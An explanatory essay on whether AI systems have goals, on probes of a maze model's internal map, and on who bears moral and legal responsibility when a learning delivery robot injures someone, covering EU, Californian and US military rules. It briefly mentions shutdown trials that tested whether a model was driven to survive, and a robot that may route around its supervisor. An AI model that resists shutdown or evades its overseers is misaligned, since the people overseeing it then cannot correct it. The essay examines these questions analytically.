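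The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes some of the model's internal numbers and predicts what is in each square of the maze. It was right about 70% of the time. On average it placed both the model's position and the goal within two squares of the truth, but it often missed walls. The researchers then used the probe's predictions to reconstruct a map of each maze and worked out the best moves on it. The model's moves agreed with these 82.5% of the time, and 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Those mistakes may therefore come from a poor picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

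This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than they fitted the reconstructed maps, and in an open maze two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so some moves would agree with the maps by chance. In the densest mazes, where chance agreement is least likely, the maps accounted for only 37.4% of the mistakes. Most importantly, Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's moves by replacing some of its internal numbers with those from a maze where the goal was elsewhere. This worked only when they replaced the numbers in every layer at once, so they have yet to show that the model uses the map their probe can read to choose its moves.

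### Does the machine have the goal, or does the observer?

In 1950 Richard Taylor objected that an observer can pick out any final condition and call it a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard update this objection by arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every score measures how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system alone.

Some of their examples are more of a problem for the mathematics than for the idea. If there is no cheese in the maze, or if the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes, every strategy does as well as random movement. MacDermott's measure gives 0 in such cases, as long as the observer models them that way. That seems right, because a score of 0 means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal. The man who searches his house for a key he left on a train would also score 0 for the goal of finding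 it. To detect his goal, an observer would have to put a key in the house on another day.

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about detail is harder to answer. They argue that no list of propositions can specify a goal completely, because every answer leads to a finer question. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and we can then ask whether cream cheese or legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it. Other agents add to the difficulty because if two mice watch each other, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put AI systems into realistic simulations with other agents and observe what they do, without first deciding what goals they have.

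They are also open to the position of researchers who accept that goals are elusive in theory but still find the measures useful, as long as people state their assumptions. They could take this position further. The questions about cheese are mostly about what the mouse would do if something changed, and an experimenter can make that change. If the mouse ignores cream cheese, that answers one of the questions. A difference that would never show in the mouse's behavior could not affect the people who live with it, though it might interest a philosopher.

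A test result can depend on the observer's starting view without being arbitrary. If two observers disagree about the robot at the barrier but compare the same two theories, both must multiply their odds by 729, and enough further moves will bring them to agree. In the shutdown trials, changing the prompt showed that "finish the task" described the model better than "survive". Neither result required a final definition of a goal.

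The supervisor in the warehouse needs a description that still predicts the robot's behavior when things change. If she suspects that the crate robot takes the back aisle to avoid her, she can move her desk to the back aisle and change nothing else. If the robot then switches to the front aisle, it is avoiding her in the only sense that matters for getting it to stop. If it keeps to the back aisle, she has ruled out a simple form of avoidance, but only if the robot has had a chance to learn where she now sits.

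## Who answers for what the robot chooses

The supervisor's test can show whether a robot is avoiding her, but not who is to blame if the robot hurts somebody while going around her. That question concerns the moral and legal sense of "not a mere tool". Philosophers have argued about it since 2004, and legislators have begun to write rules to address it.

Suppose a courier firm runs a small wheeled delivery robot on pavements. The robot stores an objective, such as delivering a parcel to 14 Mill Lane by noon, and learns from its trips how long each stretch takes. One morning roadworks slow it down, so to arrive on time it turns into a service passage behind a clinic, where no robot of its kind has driven before. A woman steps out of a side door, and the robot knocks her over and breaks her wrist. No part of the robot has failed. The maker, the firm and the dispatcher who set the deadline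 can all truthfully say that they never expected it to go there.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He started from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The operator answers for a machine that works as its maker specified, and the maker answers for one that doesn't. The operating manual marks the boundary because it tells the operator what to expect. The same rule applies to a candle, although its manual is unwritten. If somebody burns down a house with an ordinary candle, they are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

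The delivery robot fits neither half of this rule well. No manual could have told the firm about the passage, yet the robot was learning and choosing routes exactly as its maker intended. Matthias's argument can be set out in seven steps:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
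2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules by which it acts.
3. Its maker and its operator therefore cannot predict or control everything it does.
4. It would be unjust to hold them responsible for harm that they could not predict or control.
5. The machine cannot bear the responsibility itself.
6. People will keep using such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
7. There will therefore be harms for which nobody is justly responsible, although it seems that somebody should be.

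Matthias did not state the fifth step, but the conclusion needs it. One of his examples is similar to the delivery robot. He imagined an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns by experiment that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. He also argued that a machine that learns by trial and error while in use will inevitably make mistakes, because it learns by trying things that may not work. Its designer cannot remove all the errors without stopping the learning.

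The size of the gap depends on how the robot works. Matthias noted that people can inspect and correct a program made of explicit facts and rules, as Shakey's was, but can only test a neural network from outside. Testing is harder still if the network keeps learning while the robot is in use, because it changes after the maker has tested it. A maker can avoid this problem by keeping each robot's network fixed between updates, as Drexler proposed.

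The weakest step is the one from unpredictable acts to a lack of control. Suppose trials suggest that the robots injure one person in every 200,000 deliveries, and the firm makes 1,000 deliveries a day. It should then expect 365,000/200,000, or about 1.8, injuries a year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−1.825) ≈ 0.84.

The firm could foresee that its robots would probably hurt somebody within the year, even if it could not have foreseen the woman at the side door. It could have made the robots slower, kept them to known streets or set later deadlines. Matthias dismissed statistics of this kind because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. They don't, but people are often responsible for the risks they take without any such guarantee, as a drunk driver is even though he does not know whom he will hit.

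Matthias seems to have shifted his focus somewhat away from the problem of prediction. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

### Tools with owners

*Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) gives a much simpler answer. It sets out five rules that a group of British researchers drafted at a meeting in 2010. They wanted to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots with rules for the people who design, sell and use robots. One rule begins, "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." Under the rules, if a robot breaks the law, one or more people are always legally and morally responsible. The group knew that robots might learn, and concluded that designers sometimes have to think ahead and owners sometimes have to supervise users.

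Another rule is that people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot. Britain keeps a register of the people responsible for cars but does not require dog and cat owners to register. The group thought that robots should be treated like cars. With such a register, the woman outside the clinic could use the number on the robot's side to trace the firm, even though nobody was with the robot when it hit her. The maker and the firm could still share the liability.

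Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist in the group, had already defended the general view in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010). She argued that people determine a robot's goals, either directly or by deciding how it will acquire its intelligence. Damage done by a tool is ordinarily the operator's fault, or the manufacturer's if the tool was badly made. She saw no technical reason to expect moral agency from a mobile gun any more than from a dishwasher. By "slaves" she meant owned servants that are not persons. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, she said she regrets the title because readers cannot separate the word from the ownership of human beings.

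Part of her case is that companies could escape responsibility if people could blame robots. When a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station early on a Sunday, nobody is there to apologise or call a taxi for a passenger with a flight to catch. The railway saves the wages and escapes some of its duties. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, explained that the rule calling robots products was partly meant to stop makers from avoiding liability by claiming that robots are unique. A courier firm that could blame its robot would have less reason to slow it down.

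This is a good reason for a society to hold people responsible for what robots do, but it does not fully answer Matthias, who asked whether doing so would be just. Bryson describes the principles as policy, a set of advisable practices. One can agree that the firm should pay for the broken wrist and still doubt that anyone there did anything wrong.

The psychologist Tony Prescott criticised the principles on different grounds. In *Robots are not just tools* (2017), he accepted that most robots were little more than tools, but objected that the group had turned a description of present robots into a claim about what all robots must be. A robot might be both a tool and a companion, and future robots might be able to suffer, in which case people could have duties towards them. Those duties would not make the robots responsible for their own conduct, just as people have duties towards babies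 and dogs without holding them responsible for the damage they cause.

### Using an agent as an instrument

The delivery robot has goals and acts on them. In *Instrumental Robots* (2020), the philosopher Sebastian Köhler argued that this makes no difference to who is responsible, though it may make "tool" seem the wrong word for the robot. He grants that a system is an agent if it represents how things are, has a state that specifies how they should be, and acts when the two do not match. The delivery robot meets these conditions. So do dogs and small children, which he calls minimal agents, meaning agents that cannot be responsible for what they do.

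People have long used minimal agents as instruments, such as horses for riding and dogs for finding drugs. If a police dog bites a bystander, we can still ask whether the people around it are responsible, even though the dog is an agent. The trainer should have prepared the dog for the job and warned its handler about any remaining danger, and the handler should have kept it away from bystanders. Köhler thinks the standards for robots should be even stricter, because people have more control over how a robot turns out than over how a dog does.

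Köhler was answering another philosopher, Sven Nyholm, who thought that a self-driving car and the person supervising it act together. Nyholm compared them to an adult and a child who rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible. Köhler agrees about who is responsible but not about why. Two agents act together only if they share an intention, as two people do when they take a walk together. A passenger may intend to use the car to get home, while the car's only goal is to reach an address. The dispatcher in the delivery case may not even know which robot has the parcel. In Köhler's view, the adult and the passenger are responsible because they use the child and the car.

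He also replies to the point about prediction. A chess program makes moves that no human could predict, and this does no harm. If an army sends out an armed robot knowing that nobody can predict what it will do, the people who send it are reckless, and they are to blame because it is unpredictable. More often, a machine is reliable but its makers cannot rule out a rare accident. Responsibility then depends on how large the risk was, how bad the harm could be and how much care people took.

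For the delivery robot, this replaces one puzzling question with several ordinary ones. Did the maker test the robot near doorways? Did the maker tell the firm that the robot might leave its usual streets? Did the firm set deadlines that the robot could meet only by taking shortcuts? If everybody took proper care and the risk was very small, Köhler would call the injury an accident. The lack of anyone to blame would then not be a gap, because nobody ought to be blamed.

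Matthias accepted this reasoning for one of his own examples. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Matthias held that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. He thought the case changed once the vehicle learned to choose its own path, but it is hard to see why. Learning adds another risk, which people can handle carefully or carelessly.

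Even if nobody is to blame for the accident, the woman still has a broken wrist and may go weeks without pay. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, whereas Köhler wrote only about moral responsibility. The difference between the two kinds matters here because a court can order a company to pay for an injury without finding that anyone behaved badly.

### Could the robot answer for itself?

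Köhler assumes that present robots cannot be responsible for what they do. Hakli and Mäkelä went much further in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). They argued that even if engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its own values, it might not be responsible, because of where those values came from.

The example comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed so that she loses her own values and acquires Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, approves of her life just as fully. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although the same things are going on in their heads.

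Hakli and Mäkelä think that a robot resembles Beth because engineers choose its basic values and it cannot get rid of them. Learning doesn't change this, since a robot needs something to aim at, such as a reward function, before it can learn anything. The delivery robot may learn a great deal about the streets, but it uses what it learns to be punctual, which is a goal somebody else chose.

A robot trained by reward may not store the reward itself, but it did not choose the habits it learned in training, so the argument still applies. A more serious objection is that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence matters, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to growing up. The comparison with Beth is imperfect, since she lost values she had worked out for herself, while a new robot has none to lose. Much then depends on whether the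 robot could ever give up what its makers built into it. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a mercenary, raised by a tyrannical father, who rejects everything he was taught and becomes a peace activist. A robot that could do the same would be much harder to compare with Beth.

If their argument succeeds, it supports the step that Matthias left unstated, that the machine cannot bear the responsibility. That makes his conclusion harder to reject for anyone who accepts the rest of his argument, but it doesn't establish that the firm is responsible.

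Other philosophers doubt that a robot acts. Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that acting requires intentions, that forming an intention requires thinking of oneself as "I", and that no amount of programming can produce this. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, replied that her standard is too high even for people. A caveman escaping a tiger, for example, may not have time to think "I shall climb this tree" before he climbs it. Berkich preferred Donald Davidson's account, on which someone acts intentionally if a favourable attitude towards a result, and a belief about how to achieve it, cause the action in the right way. He thought the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity came closer to meeting this standard. Mission control gave them a destination, and they built maps, compared routes and chose one. He called this intention "of the crudest sort", and acknowledged that more argument was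 needed to show that a computer can have beliefs and attitudes at all.

The delivery robot is much like the rovers, so on this account it may have turned into the passage intentionally, in a crude sense. But that is far from enough to make it blameworthy. A dog that digs up a flower bed also intends to dig, but it isn't to blame for the damage.

An undated essay, *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, argues instead that a designed machine has only derived agency, which comes from its designer or, if it learned by reward, from whoever gave the rewards. This holds even if the machine surprises its designer. In the essay's example, Ted, a paranoid survivalist, builds an armed robot that shoots anyone whose face is not in its database of friends. The robot adds friends by watching whom Ted talks to at the door. One day the regular postman is ill, and the robot kills his substitute.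 It makes sense to scrap the robot and put Ted in a secure hospital, but not to do the reverse. Samuel also traced a machine's "subsidiary intentions" back to its programmer.

Ted is an easy case because he wanted strangers dead. Nobody at the courier firm wanted anyone hurt, so the robot cannot have derived an intention to injure from them. It derived the aim of being punctual, and the firm's responsibility depends on how carelessly the firm used a robot to pursue that aim.

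### Choosing a route and having a reason

In engineering, "autonomous" usually means that a machine works without human control. The business ethicists John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim dispute this usage in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019) and call such a machine independent. A care robot that finds its own means of making dinner might put its owner's cat in the microwave, and it would still be independent. To be autonomous in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, an agent must also act for reasons coherent enough to explain what it does.

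Hooker and Kim test reasons by asking whether an action would still achieve its purpose if everyone with the same reasons did the same. Suppose a self-driving ambulance uses its siren for a non-emergency patient because the siren saves time. If all ambulances did this, drivers would ignore sirens and no time would be saved, so the reason fails the test. A designer might hide the problem by writing a separate rule for each route and each hour of the day, since one such rule would hardly affect how drivers behave. Hooker and Kim therefore apply the test to the general reason behind the rules.

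For the delivery robot, the general reason might be: if a short cut saves time, take it. Suppose the passage saves one robot four minutes, and every other robot that uses it at the same time adds half a minute. With eight others in the passage, the saving is

4 − 8 × 0.5 = 0 minutes,

so the reason fails the test if nine or more robots would follow it at once. But this failure is about congestion and has nothing to do with the woman's wrist. In a town with three robots, the reason would pass.

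Hooker and Kim's second principle applies more directly to the injury. It says that an agent must not choose a plan that it is rationally bound to believe will interfere with someone else's plan, such as a plan to walk out of a door. Whether the robot broke this principle depends on what it had reason to believe about the door. Köhler would ask its makers much the same question.

The robot probably could not take either test. Hooker and Kim regard a neural network's output as a cause of behaviour, not a reason for it, and want an autonomous machine to produce reasons that people can examine. Present robots do not meet this standard of autonomy, even those that write down their next step. Until machines can meet it, Hooker and Kim would apply the ethical tests to the designer.

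### What the law requires before an accident

Legislators have already made rules, although philosophers still disagree about who is responsible. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It includes rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can work with different degrees of autonomy. A small delivery robot would normally come under it, unless it is approved as a road vehicle.

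The regulation puts the duties on the manufacturer, whose risk assessment must cover hazards that may arise as the machine's behaviour develops as intended. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and permitted space. It must also record data about safety decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. An independent body must assess any self-evolving system that uses machine learning and performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping, before it is sold.

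These rules let the robot choose its route but require somebody to define the limits. If the maker limited the robot to a list of mapped pavements, the control system should have kept it out of the passage. If the maker allowed it the whole town, the risk assessment should have covered passages and side doors. Either way, if nobody foresaw the route, the question is whether the maker prepared adequately.

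### Who pays afterwards

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation and counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older robots remain under the 1985 rules.

The woman would have to prove that the robot was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This nearly reverses Matthias's argument, because it treats the unpredictability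 that he thought would excuse the maker as a reason to hold the maker liable.

Under the directive, if the woman can show that the robot broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, such as one in the Machinery Regulation, the court presumes that the robot was defective, and the maker has to prove otherwise. A court can also ease her burden of proof if the technology is so complex that proving her case would be excessively difficult. The maker still has some defences, including that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

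Blame and payment can therefore come apart, depending on what an investigation finds.

| Finding | Who seems to be to blame | The woman's best claim in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The maker never tested the robot near doorways | The maker | Against the maker, for a defective product |
| The firm raised the robot's top speed against the maker's instructions | The firm | Against the firm, under national law on carelessness |
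| Both took proper care, and the risk was very small | Nobody | Against the maker, if the court still finds that the robot was less safe than people may expect |

In the last case she might receive no compensation, because a product can injure someone without being defective. This may be the closest thing left to a responsibility gap. A legislature could close it by requiring insurance, without deciding whether anyone deserved blame.

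Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's definition of AI covers systems that vary in their autonomy and work out from their inputs how to produce outputs for a given objective. The delivery robot fits this definition, so if the accident happened in Sacramento, neither the maker nor the courier firm could defend itself by saying that the robot chose the passage by itself.

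AB 316 does not make defendants automatically liable. They may still offer evidence about what caused the injury, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether somebody else was at fault. The firm might argue that no reasonable company would have expected a robot to enter that passage. Matthias's point about prediction still applies here, but as a question for a judge or jury to decide on the facts. The firm's records of earlier short cuts could count against it.

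### Who selects the target

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, instead classifies weapons mainly by whether an operator selects the targets. A weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if a person is watching and can override it. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Hooker and Kim quote a similar definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross, based on selecting and attacking targets without human intervention.

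A homing torpedo that an officer sends after one particular ship is therefore semi-autonomous, even though it works out every turn itself. Under this definition, choosing the means doesn't by itself make a weapon autonomous. The delivery robot isn't a weapon, but the same definition would make it semi-autonomous, because the dispatcher selected 14 Mill Lane and the robot selected only the route.

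The distinction between choosing a target and choosing a means is not always clear, because a target can be a means. If a commander orders a drone to destroy a certain tank, the commander has selected the target. If the order is to keep a road clear, destroying that tank is one way to carry it out, and the drone may select it. With a broader objective, more of the important decisions are choices of means, which the robot may make.

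The directive leaves the duties with people in both cases. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and whoever authorises, directs or operates the weapon must do so with care and within the law of war. These duties make the commander who gave the drone the broader order answerable for that order. Because they are the department's instructions to its own staff, they do not by themselves give an injured civilian a right to compensation.
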